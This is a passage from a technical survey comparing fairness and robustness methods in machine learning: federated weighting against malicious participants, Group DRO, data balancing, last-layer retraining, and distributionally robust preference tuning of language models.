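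Trivedi and colleagues prove that a bank's weight falls whenever its reported gap rises, and that every bank keeps some weight. The server also shortens any update longer than a limit $C$, so no bank can move the shared model by more than $\omega_kC$ in a round. One of the researchers checked the main proofs with the Lean proof assistant. The extra computation is negligible, but the limit shortened 9% to 31% of honest updates in the experiments.

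These guarantees concern influence and do not ensure that the shared model is fair. They also assume that a bank willing to corrupt the model will report its gap honestly. Trivedi and colleagues call this the sharpest limitation of their method and suggest that banks might one day have to prove they calculated their scores correctly. The formula also cannot distinguish a malicious bank from an honest one whose customers are hard to serve equally. Both lose influence, and with $\eta=1.01$ the remaining weight can be well below 1%.

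The experiments used three participants, one of them malicious. On credit card data from Taiwan, the method cut the attacker's weight by 41% relative to equal weighting when the attack reduced the accuracy of the attacker's model by only about half a percentage point, and by 54% when it reduced accuracy by about four points. On the Adult dataset, the attacker received slightly more than a third of the weight in all but the strongest attack, because the honest participants' models were already so unfair that the attacker's looked comparatively fair.

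A rule that compares each participant with the average, like the one in the earlier method FairFed, could adapt to such a population, but an attacker could keep its weight by staying close to that average. In one test, FairFed removed a participant completely. With ten participants on the Taiwanese data and no attackers, Fairis had a larger average gap than ordinary averaging by dataset size (0.467 compared with 0.426), although there were only three runs and their results varied widely.

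Local scores can also hide unfairness across the whole population. Suppose one bank approves all of its reliable applicants, 99 from the majority and one from the minority, while another refuses all of its reliable applicants, one from the majority and 99 from the minority. Each bank treats the two groups identically and reports a gap of zero. Together, however, they approve 99% of reliable majority applicants and 1% of reliable minority applicants. Neither Fairis nor FairFed can detect this.

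The comparison also leaves out FairTrade, which searches for good compromises between accuracy and fairness. In an earlier study of a similar attack on Adult, the gap between groups was 0.049 with FairTrade and 0.442 with FairFed. Trivedi and colleagues call a direct comparison with FairTrade the most important experiment missing from their paper.

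## Do fair and robust methods beat ordinary training in large comparisons?

A new method can look good beside weak or badly tuned rivals. To find out how much fairness and robustness methods add to ordinary training, Gardner and colleagues trained more than 340,000 configurations of 17 kinds of model on eight datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and two newer sets of US census records. Each dataset had four groups defined by two attributes, usually race and sex. The models came from four families:

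- three fairness methods, which adjust the data before training, the training itself or the decisions afterwards
- seven robustness methods, including Group DRO and versions of DRO with CVaR and chi-square sets
- four tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees
- logistic regression, support vector machines and ordinary neural networks

The tree ensembles had no fairness or robustness step, but they matched or beat the fairness and robustness methods on overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the accuracy gap between groups. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost, a popular tree ensemble, was significantly better than Group DRO and chi-square DRO, both overall and for the worst group. A robustness method had the highest worst-group accuracy on Adult, and a fairness method did on a dataset about crime in US communities, but neither lead was statistically significant. Trees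 also took much less computing time. On the largest dataset, 12,000 XGBoost configurations took one day on an ordinary processor, while 3,250 configurations of chi-square DRO took 58 days of graphics-processor time.

The evidence is stronger for fairness methods than for robustness methods. All three fairness methods used boosted trees, so comparing them with plain boosted trees isolates the effect of the fairness step. The robustness methods used neural networks, because these methods need gradients that trees don't provide, and networks often do worse than trees on this kind of data. A bank has good reason to try trees first, but the study can't show whether DRO improves a network, or whether it would improve trees if the two could be combined.

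### Models that do well on only one measure

Overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy usually rose together, with a median correlation of 0.87. Violations of demographic parity and equalised odds also moved together (0.79). But there was little correlation between accuracy, parity and robust measures such as CVaR. Gardner and colleagues found that the DRO model with the lowest CVaR could have far lower worst-group accuracy than the DRO model with the highest overall accuracy. For XGBoost, choosing the model by CVaR instead of overall accuracy barely reduced worst-group accuracy.

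CVaR can mislead, because a model that is right 90% of the time can have a worse CVaR than a coin toss. Suppose a loan model gives the correct answer a probability of 95% for nine applicants in ten and 5% for the tenth. The logarithmic loss for the tenth applicant is 3.0, which is also the model's CVaR at $\alpha=10\%$. A model that gives each answer a probability of 50% for every applicant has a loss of 0.69 on all of them, and therefore a lower CVaR.

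Gardner and colleagues could judge fair and robust methods by the same measures because both usually aim for good results in the worst group and small gaps between groups. In that sense, the two fields have converged on their goals. But worst-case risk and equalised odds were only weakly correlated across these models, which is evidence against the stronger claim that achieving one goal also achieves the other.

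### Hospital records

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reached a similar result with medical data in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*. They used three databases, with 212,140, 30,680 and 21,139 patients, to predict deaths in hospital, long stays and readmissions. They grouped patients by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity, and compared ordinary training with four alternatives: a separate model for each group, equal sampling of the groups, choosing settings by the worst group's results, and five versions of Group DRO.

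With few exceptions, no alternative did better than ordinary training for any group. There was room for improvement, since the model predicting deaths in the largest database had an AUC of 0.85 for women and 0.78 for men. The exceptions were mostly small improvements in calibration. For example, equal sampling reduced the calibration error for Black patients from 0.0065 to 0.0030.

DRO over age groups made the predictions of death worse, particularly for younger patients. This is probably because DRO compares the groups' losses, which depend heavily on how common the outcome is. About 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 90 died in hospital, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 45. A model that predicted the group's death rate for every patient would have an average logarithmic loss of 0.17 in the older group and 0.04 in the younger one. DRO would therefore concentrate on the older group even if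 nothing could improve the predictions for that group.

Pfohl and colleagues tried subtracting the part of the loss that comes from the death rate, an adjustment of the kind Słowik and Bottou recommend. This version did the least damage but didn't beat ordinary training. They conclude that helping a poorly served group may require more patients from that group or more informative measurements. But their datasets were large, and they note that the methods might help more when data are scarce or one group is extremely small.

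### Training twice

Robustness methods have produced much larger gains on images and text with spurious correlations. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a method for developers who have no group labels in their training data:

1. Train an ordinary model for a short time.
2. Collect the set $E$ of training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a new model, counting each example in $E$ $\lambda$ times:
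$$\min_\theta\;\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(f_\theta(x),y).$$

Like EIIL, Just Train Twice assumes that a briefly trained model relies on easy clues, so its mistakes include many of the waterbirds on land. DRO with CVaR also emphasises examples with high losses, but it reselects them throughout training, whereas Just Train Twice selects them once. Across four datasets, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points, closing 75% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO, but lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points.

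### Balancing the data

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tuned ordinary training as carefully as the methods they compared it with. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method and ran each combination five times. They also tested two simple ways of balancing the data. One discards examples until all groups, or all classes, are the same size, and the other samples from smaller groups or classes more often.

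The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. For every column except the last, the researchers chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. For the last column, they used average accuracy.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean | Mean, settings chosen without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 57.9 |
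| Just Train Twice | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Classes balanced by sampling | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Classes balanced by discarding | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 | 45.2 |
| Groups balanced by sampling | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Groups balanced by discarding | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 65.6 |

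The advantage of Just Train Twice over ordinary training shrank to 0.6 points, mainly because ordinary training did much better. Ordinary training reached 79.7% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, compared with 41.1% under the standard settings that Sagawa and colleagues first tried.

Discarding data to equalise the groups produced the highest score on Waterbirds, even though it left only 56 images in each of the four groups, or 224 of the original 4,795. Group DRO had the highest mean across all four datasets only because of MultiNLI. On the other three, it averaged 81.3%, compared with 82.2% for discarding. Equalising the groups in MultiNLI means discarding 96% of the data to remove a clue that affects few examples, since only 7% of the sentence pairs contain one of the misleading negation words.

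Discarding examples also depended less on regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation, discarding lost 1.5 points, while Group DRO lost 10.3 and balancing groups by sampling lost 12. Theory explains this for logistic regression. If a straight line can separate the classes, training without regularisation converges to the line farthest from the nearest examples. Weighting examples doesn't change their distance from the line, so it has no effect, but discarding examples can change which ones are nearest.

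### The value of group labels

The last column of the table shows how much these methods depend on group labels for choosing settings. Every method lost between 10 and 24 points when its settings were chosen without them. Group DRO fell to 65.6%, even though it still had group labels for the whole training set. Ordinary training scored 73.5% when the researchers used group labels only to choose its settings. Group labels for a smaller validation set therefore helped more than group labels for all the training data. When neither method had any group labels, Just Train Twice did worse than ordinary training, so it avoids the need for them only in the training step.

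In the hospital study, choosing settings by the worst group's results made little difference. This may be partly because the two literatures define groups differently. The groups in the image and text benchmarks combine a label with a misleading attribute, as in "blond men". A model that neglects the rare label misclassifies everyone in such a group, and changing the weights can correct this. Pfohl and colleagues grouped patients only by demographics, so every group contained both outcomes.

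Experiments on the Adult dataset fit this explanation. Gardner and colleagues defined groups by race and sex and found no significant benefit from robustness methods. Konti and colleagues defined groups by race and income, the label being predicted, and found that Group DRO helped a lot. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the second experiment also changed the mix of education levels, and its ordinary model, only 55% accurate on average, was a much weaker starting point than the models in Gardner's study.

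### Retraining only the last layer

A neural network turns an image into a list of features, and its last layer combines them into a prediction. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that the features are often good even when the predictions are not. A network they trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, which rose to 93.7% when they tested it on the same kinds of birds against plain grey backgrounds. This was close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. Even a network trained without any waterbirds on land or landbirds on water scored 94% on grey backgrounds, compared with 38.4% on the usual test images.

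Pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, probably helped these networks. In experiments without pretraining, the researchers joined an easy image to a harder one and made the easy image a misleading clue. They could usually recover the harder image's label from the features, except when the harder image was much more complex than the clue and the clue had been right in every training example.

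Their method, deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Train a new last layer on a small set of held-out examples with equal numbers from every group.

The third step is logistic regression, which takes minutes on one graphics processor even for very large datasets. The table compares worst-group accuracy.

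| Method | Where it uses group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nowhere | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation data, for settings | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation data, for settings and the last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation data | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

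Last-layer retraining nearly matches Group DRO without group labels for the training set. It has an advantage over Just Train Twice because it also trains on the group-labelled validation examples, which Just Train Twice uses only to choose settings. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such examples should train on them.

*Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) proposed a similar method in the same month, training the features and the last layer on separate parts of the training data. A network can lose useful information before its last layer, so *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) retrained the classifier on features selected from all layers. This improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

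### Which problems the methods solve

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data, training more than 10,000 models. It distinguished four problems: a spurious correlation, a rare label, a rare attribute, and an attribute missing from the training data. In the main comparison, no method had access to group labels.

The methods improved worst-group accuracy for spurious correlations and rare labels, barely changed it for rare attributes, and lowered it for missing attributes. Yang and colleagues then used balanced data to train either the features or the last layer, and trained the other part in the ordinary way. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ordinary training.

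| Part trained on balanced data | Spurious correlation | Rare label | Rare attribute | Missing attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | −0.3 | −0.2 | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| Last layer | +8.1 | +11.9 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

The methods helped least when an attribute was rare. Small protected groups often present this problem, which is one of the most common in fairness. On one set of chest X-rays where it was the main problem, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 68.6% and the best alternative reached 68.7%. This is partly because methods such as Group DRO had no group labels and balanced the class labels instead, which does little for a group that differs only in being small.

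Yang and colleagues also found a way to choose settings without group labels. On six datasets, they compared several rules for when to stop training against the best possible stopping point. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 15.0 points, while stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy lowered it by only 1.8. The worst-class rule probably works because the worst group in these benchmarks often has the rare label. It can't be used to detect a model that is equally accurate on both classes but makes most of its mistakes on one protected group.

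Yang and colleagues found that high worst-group accuracy often went with low worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's predictions of a label that are correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are ill. One model flags 40 of them and 10 healthy patients, and another flags 45 of them and 95 healthy patients. If the two groups are ill and healthy patients, the second model has higher worst-group accuracy (90% versus 80%), but a smaller share of the patients it flags are ill (32% versus 80%). Sufficiency, when applied to yes-or-no decisions, compares precision between groups, so a method that only pursues worst-group accuracy doesn't guarantee sufficiency.

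Pretraining on larger and more varied image collections consistently improved worst-group accuracy. As with the tree ensembles, models that were better overall also did better on the worst group.

### From robustness to fairness

Fairness researchers soon adopted last-layer retraining. Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, credit Kirichenko and colleagues with the idea, and they presented the paper at a workshop on spurious correlations. They wanted to solve a problem that Cherepanova and others had described in 2021, in which a large network trained with a fairness penalty satisfies it on the training data but is still unfair to new people. Once a network fits every training example, the fairness objective has nothing left to correct, as happened with Group DRO before Sagawa and colleagues added strong regularisation.

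Mao and colleagues froze all but the last layer of an ordinary network, then retrained that layer on balanced data with a fairness objective. The table shows their results on the CelebA hair-colour task, with sex as the protected attribute. The gap is the difference between men and women in true positive rate or in false positive rate, whichever is larger.

| Training | Equalised odds gap | Worst-group accuracy |
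|---|---|---|
| Whole network, with a fairness objective | 0.499 | 39.3% |
| Last layer, on unbalanced data | 0.327 | 59.8% |
| Last layer, on balanced data | 0.207 | 73.2% |
| Last layer, on balanced data with a fairness objective | 0.107 | 80.3% |

The first and last rows each combine two models, one trained with a penalty for unequal odds and another trained to help the worst group. The middle rows each describe a single model, and they are more direct evidence of convergence. Balancing the data, a technique from robustness research, improved both measures without any fairness objective. Adding the equalised odds penalty then halved the remaining gap, while weighted accuracy fell from 90.8% to 89.2%.

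There is a mathematical reason for the two measures to improve together here. The four groups combine hair colour with sex. If the lowest accuracy in any of them is $w$, the accuracies of men and women with the same hair colour both lie between $w$ and 1, so

$$\text{equalised odds gap}\le 1-w.$$

A worst-group accuracy of 80.3% therefore guarantees a gap of at most 0.197. A small gap doesn't guarantee high worst-group accuracy, since a model that guesses at random has no gap and an accuracy of 50%. The guarantee doesn't hold if the groups are just men and women, because a group's overall accuracy combines different kinds of mistakes.

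On UTKFace, where the task was to tell whether someone was over 35, the gap was 0.141 with full fair training and 0.104 with a balanced last layer. Adding the fairness penalty to the balanced last layer lowered the gap to 0.026, so the fairness objective contributed most of the improvement.

### Benchmarks since 2024

Recent benchmarks extend these tests without overturning their results. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compares ten fairness methods under seven fairness criteria. It cites Cruz and Hardt's earlier finding that changing the data or the training never gives a better compromise between fairness and accuracy than taking an excellent ordinary model and setting a separate threshold for each group. This finding agrees with Gardner's results. However, separate thresholds require knowing each person's group when making a decision.

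Defrance and colleagues also point out that accuracy is misleading if the labels are biased. One of their datasets has both people's guesses about how 856 pupils would do at school and the pupils' actual results, so a developer can train a model on the guesses and test it on the results. Comparisons that train and test on the same biased labels may understate the benefit of fairness methods.

*Face4FairShifts* (2025) provides face images for research on both fairness and robustness across visual settings. Most of the five fairness methods it tests were less accurate, and violated demographic parity and equalised odds more, than on other datasets. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) reweights the test data from Adult and COMPAS to imitate a new mix of groups. One method it compares, Shifty, returns no model when it can't find an acceptable one. This happened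 in up to half of the runs at some fairness limits, and the comparison excludes those runs.

Mehta compares robustness methods on images, text and the Adult data, and reports that all of them improve worst-group accuracy. But Mehta also says that every model was a ResNet-50, which can't be right for text or tables unless they were converted first, because ResNet-50 is an image network. Mehta also reports a worst-group accuracy of 75.2% for last-layer retraining on Waterbirds, far below the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues measured. These figures are too doubtful to count against Gardner's findings.

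Methods that score well on the standard benchmarks may do worse when the makeup of the groups changes. When Jo and colleagues altered the mix of species within the minority groups of Waterbirds, a rival method called PDE lost about 34.7% of its worst-group accuracy, though it had slightly outperformed their method on the original test. Like most researchers in the area, Jo and colleagues used group labels in the validation data to choose their settings.

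## Are the same methods used to make language models fair and robust?

A loan model's guess is right or wrong, but a question to a language model often has several acceptable answers. Developers therefore tune these models on people's preferences. They show people a prompt $x$ and two answers, and record which answer each person prefers. They usually assume that every answer has a hidden reward $r$, and that

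$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a reward model to predict these choices, then tunes the language model $\pi$ to earn a high reward while staying close to its starting version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The ideal result is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

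where a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it started.

This procedure can make a model express only the majority's view. Suppose 90% of the people comparing answers belong to a majority group. In that group, 80% prefer answer A to answer B, but only 10% of the minority do. Overall, 73% of people prefer A, so the reward model scores A about 1 higher than B. With $\beta=0.1$, tuning multiplies the odds of A over B by about 21,000. The tuned model will almost never give answer B, although 27% of people prefer it.

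### One reward model for two groups

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, argue that a single reward model can't represent such groups. If group $u$ has a share $\eta_u$ of the data and prefers A with probability $p_u$, the reward model learns the average $p=\sum_u\eta_up_u$. With two groups $u$ and $v$,

$$|p-p_u|=(1-\eta_u)\,|p_v-p_u|.$$

In the example, the average is 7 points from the majority's preferences and 63 points from the minority's. More data from the same mix of people would not change this. Chakraborty and colleagues derive lower bounds on the reward model's error for a group and on the reward the group loses after tuning. Both bounds grow as the group gets smaller or its preferences get more unusual.

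They call this an impossibility result, but it applies only to a reward model that doesn't know whose preferences it is predicting. Separate reward models would fit both groups, though a language model that gives everyone the same answers would still have to compromise. Chakraborty and colleagues choose the compromise with a version of minimax fairness:

$$\max_\pi\min_u\;\mathbb E_\pi[r_u(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

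The last term measures how far the model has moved from its starting version. Their algorithm doesn't need group labels, but the developer must choose the number of groups:

1. Assign each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices.
2. Retrain each reward model on the choices of its own people, and return to step 1 until the assignments settle.
3. Find the group with the lowest expected reward under the current language model, update the model to raise that reward, and repeat this step.

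The third step compares rewards between groups, which preference data can't justify. Adding 5 to every reward in one group's model doesn't change its predictions, because they depend only on differences between rewards, but it may change which group appears worst off.

In a small experiment with film reviews, 80% of the preferences favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Tuning with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min method produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because the two preferences are compatible.

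A larger experiment used a seven-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 comparing answers in place of people. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, a single reward model predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices but only 42.0% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, preferred the tuned model's answers to the original model's. It gives averages over three pairs of groups, and group B is the minority when the groups differ in size.

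| Method | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, ten to one | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| One reward model, equal numbers | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Max-min | 56.6% | 57.2% |

The max-min method learned its rewards from equal numbers of both groups, so the second row is the right comparison. The method scores 4.3 points higher than that row for group B, a difference of about two of the 50 test prompts. Balancing the data produced a larger gain of 7.5 points, much as it did on the image benchmarks.

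### Group DRO with a preference loss

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply Group DRO to preferences directly. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Solving the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers are compared. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, the loss is

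$$\ell_\pi=-\log\sigma(\beta h_\pi),\qquad h_\pi=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Ordinary DPO minimises the average of this loss. Ramesh and colleagues minimise its worst group average:

$$\min_\pi\max_{\alpha\in\Delta}\sum_g\alpha_g\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D_g}[\ell_\pi].$$

Here $\mathcal D_g$ is the data from group $g$, and the weights $\alpha_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. This is Group DRO's objective with the same uncertainty set but a different loss. The weights also follow Group DRO's exponential update, but training uses one comparison at a time. Each step draws a group with probability proportional to its size, then draws one comparison from that group. It multiplies the group's weight by $e^{\eta N\ell_\pi/N_g}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, $N$ is the total number of comparisons and $N_g$ is the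 number from group $g$, and then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Training then updates the model to lower its loss on that comparison, with a step proportional to $\alpha_gN/N_g$.

The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for group size. A group that supplies a tenth of the data comes up in a tenth of the steps, but each of those steps counts ten times as much.

Ramesh and colleagues also add the group's identity to the prompt, so the model can answer different groups differently. Without that information, the model would learn nothing from the comparison between A and B under their objective, because moving towards A would raise the minority's loss and moving towards B would raise the majority's. The model would keep its original odds, and each group would have a loss of 0.69, the same as from a coin toss.

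As with Group DRO on the hospital data, the objective can also focus on a group whose loss no model can reduce further. If the members of one group split evenly on every comparison, no model can achieve a loss below 0.69 for them. For a group whose members agree 90% of the time, the minimum is 0.33. Adjusting for the lowest loss achievable for each group might help here too.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on real opinions by tuning Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They treated each country's most popular answer as preferred and a random other answer as rejected. They replaced the DPO loss with a squared loss, $(h_\pi-\frac1{2\beta})^2$, which discourages extreme confidence. Over five runs, their method reduced the highest loss for any country, raised the lowest accuracy and narrowed the gap between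 countries.

If the group numbers follow the order of the list, Egypt and Japan were the worst-served countries. Japan supplied the most data, so giving small groups more weight would not have solved its problem. Treating each country's most popular answer as the right one still discards minority opinions within that country. Ramesh and colleagues add that their method offers little advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

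### The same worst case without a fairness aim

Other researchers use DRO to make language models robust to new prompts, changing tastes or unreliable preference data, without aiming to treat groups fairly. They also minimise a preference loss under the worst distribution in an uncertainty set, but they choose different sets from those used for fairness.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) guards against changes in the prompts. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) varies only the recorded preferences, on the grounds that more data reduces uncertainty about prompts and answers but not the noise in human judgement. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) lets the whole dataset vary within a Wasserstein or KL ball. Its KL version gives comparison $i$, with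 loss $\ell_i$, a weight proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, so a lower $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the highest losses. Ramesh and colleagues apply the same exponential rule to the accumulated losses of groups.

Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, change the loss as well. In each round, the current model $\pi_t$ writes two answers, and a reward model scores them. The new model minimises

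$$\Big(\frac1\eta\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2\mid x)}\Big]-\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2$$

under the worst distribution in a Wasserstein, KL or chi-square ball. For a chi-square ball of radius $\rho$, the worst case is

$$\inf_u\Big\{u+\sqrt{(1+\rho)\,\mathbb E[(\ell-u)_+^2]}\Big\}.$$

Hashimoto and colleagues penalised the same squared excess over a threshold to protect speakers of minority dialects. (Sahu and Wells print $2\rho$ where the formula should have $1+\rho$. Their expression has no minimum when $\rho$ is below a half.)

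Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, combine three uncertainty sets. The groups' proportions can move a limited distance from those in training, each prompt's numerical representation can shift slightly, and up to a fraction $\rho$ of the preferences can flip. If $M=\beta h_\pi$, allowing flips changes the loss to

$$\log(1+e^{-M})+\rho\max(M,0).$$

For $\rho$ below a half, this is lowest when $\sigma(M)=1-\rho$. With $\rho=5\%$, training therefore doesn't reward the model for becoming more than 95% confident in a recorded preference. The method reduces to that of Ramesh and colleagues if no prompt can shift, no preference can flip, and the groups' proportions can vary freely.

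| Work | Loss | What the worst case can change |
|---|---|---|
| Ramesh and colleagues | DPO or squared | Proportions of known groups |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Expected reward, with the sign reversed | Proportions of inferred groups |
| *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* | DPO | Prompts |
| *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* | DPO | Preferences |
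| Xu and colleagues | DPO | The whole dataset |
| Sahu and Wells | Squared error in reward differences | The whole dataset |
| Jian and Yang | DPO | Group proportions, prompts and preferences |

A robustness method not designed for fairness can still protect a minority if its uncertainty set is large enough. A group with share $\alpha$ has a KL divergence of at most $\log(1/\alpha)$ from the whole population, so a KL ball of radius about 2.3 covers every group with a share of at least 10%. As with CVaR, the bound may be loose. But if two groups ask the same questions and want different answers, changing only the mix of prompts does not help the minority.

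### Gains under shift

The experiments with these methods show gains under some shifts, but they don't measure results for groups of people. Xu and colleagues tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on preferences generated by a reward model. Compared with ordinary DPO, their KL method raised the model's instruction-following score from 0.62 to between 0.72 and 0.75, but lowered its multi-step reasoning score from 0.44 to about 0.35.

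Sahu and Wells tested models on preferences they had not used for training. They counted how often tuning raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. For models of the same size, the figure was 72.9% with DPO, 75.0% with their loss alone, and 78.0% when they added the chi-square ball. Changing the loss thus added about two percentage points, and robustness added three.

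Jian and Yang reported worst-group accuracy, but for six groups they formed by clustering prompts and answers. When they changed the groups' proportions, a small model's worst-group accuracy was 76.2% with ordinary DPO, 76.8% with only the group part of their method, 80.4% with only the prompt part, and 81.7% with all three parts. Protecting against small changes in prompts therefore helped the worst group more than reweighting the groups did.

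### Using DRO against stereotypes

In *RobustDebias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) use distributionally robust optimization (DRO) to reduce stereotypes in BERT and three related models, which predict missing words. They train the models to fill gaps in sentences that mention gender, race or religion. A second network sorts the sentences into six groups, with more weight on the rarer topics, and training concentrates on the largest losses within groups.

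The groups here are types of sentences. Lowering the highest loss among them does not directly require a model to treat "he" and "she" alike, so any reduction in stereotypes is indirect, and the researchers have to measure it.

They used three tests. StereoSet measures how often a model scores a stereotypical completion higher than an anti-stereotypical one, and separately how often it scores a meaningful completion higher than a nonsensical one. CrowS-Pairs compares the probabilities a model assigns to stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. SEAT measures how closely a model's internal representations associate groups with stereotypical attributes. The table shows the results for BERT.

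| Measure | Ideal | Ordinary training | Group DRO | RobustDebias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, stereotypes | 50 | 59.2 | 59.8 | 52.3 |
| StereoSet, meaningful completions | 100 | 83.8 | 84.7 | 85.4 |
| SEAT, gender | 0 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| SEAT, race | 0 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| SEAT, religion | 0 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 50 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 52.3 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 50 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 56.7 |
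| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 50 | 65.0 | 62.9 | 50.9 |

RobustDebias reduced BERT's stereotypes on every measure without making it worse at choosing meaningful completions. Group DRO, with the three topics as groups, barely improved most of the scores, so DRO alone was not enough. RobustDebias also brought the other three models' StereoSet scores closer to 50, with RoBERTa's falling from 65.1 to 54.9.

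The comparison with other methods for reducing stereotypes is less clear. Gandhi and colleagues describe RobustDebias as best or second-best on CrowS-Pairs, but its race score of 56.7 is the furthest from the ideal of 50 among the five methods they list. RobustDebias does handle all three topics in one model, while some of the others need a separate model for each. The paper is inconsistent about whether the results come from one training run or an average of five, which makes small differences hard to interpret. Even a score of 50 can hide opposite biases that cancel out.

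### Preferred answers and fair decisions

Better results for the worst-served preference group need not make a model's decisions fairer. The people who compare answers may not be the people the decisions affect, and even if they are, they may be judging something unrelated to the decisions. Suppose a bank tunes a language model until minority customers like its explanations as much as majority customers do, then uses it to assess loan applications. The model could still refuse reliable minority applicants more often than reliable majority applicants. A lower StereoSet score would not rule this out either, because the test measures which sentences a model rates as more likely, not its loan decisions.

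Ramesh and colleagues measured how well a model ranked survey answers, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 judge a model's responses, and Gandhi and colleagues measured stereotypes in text. None of the three teams tested whether such gains carry over to loan decisions. A developer could do so by tuning two copies of a model, one on the average preference loss and one on the worst group's, and having both assess the same loan applications from people whose repayment is known. Comparing how often each copy refused applicants who had repaid, in every protected group, would test equal opportunity directly.
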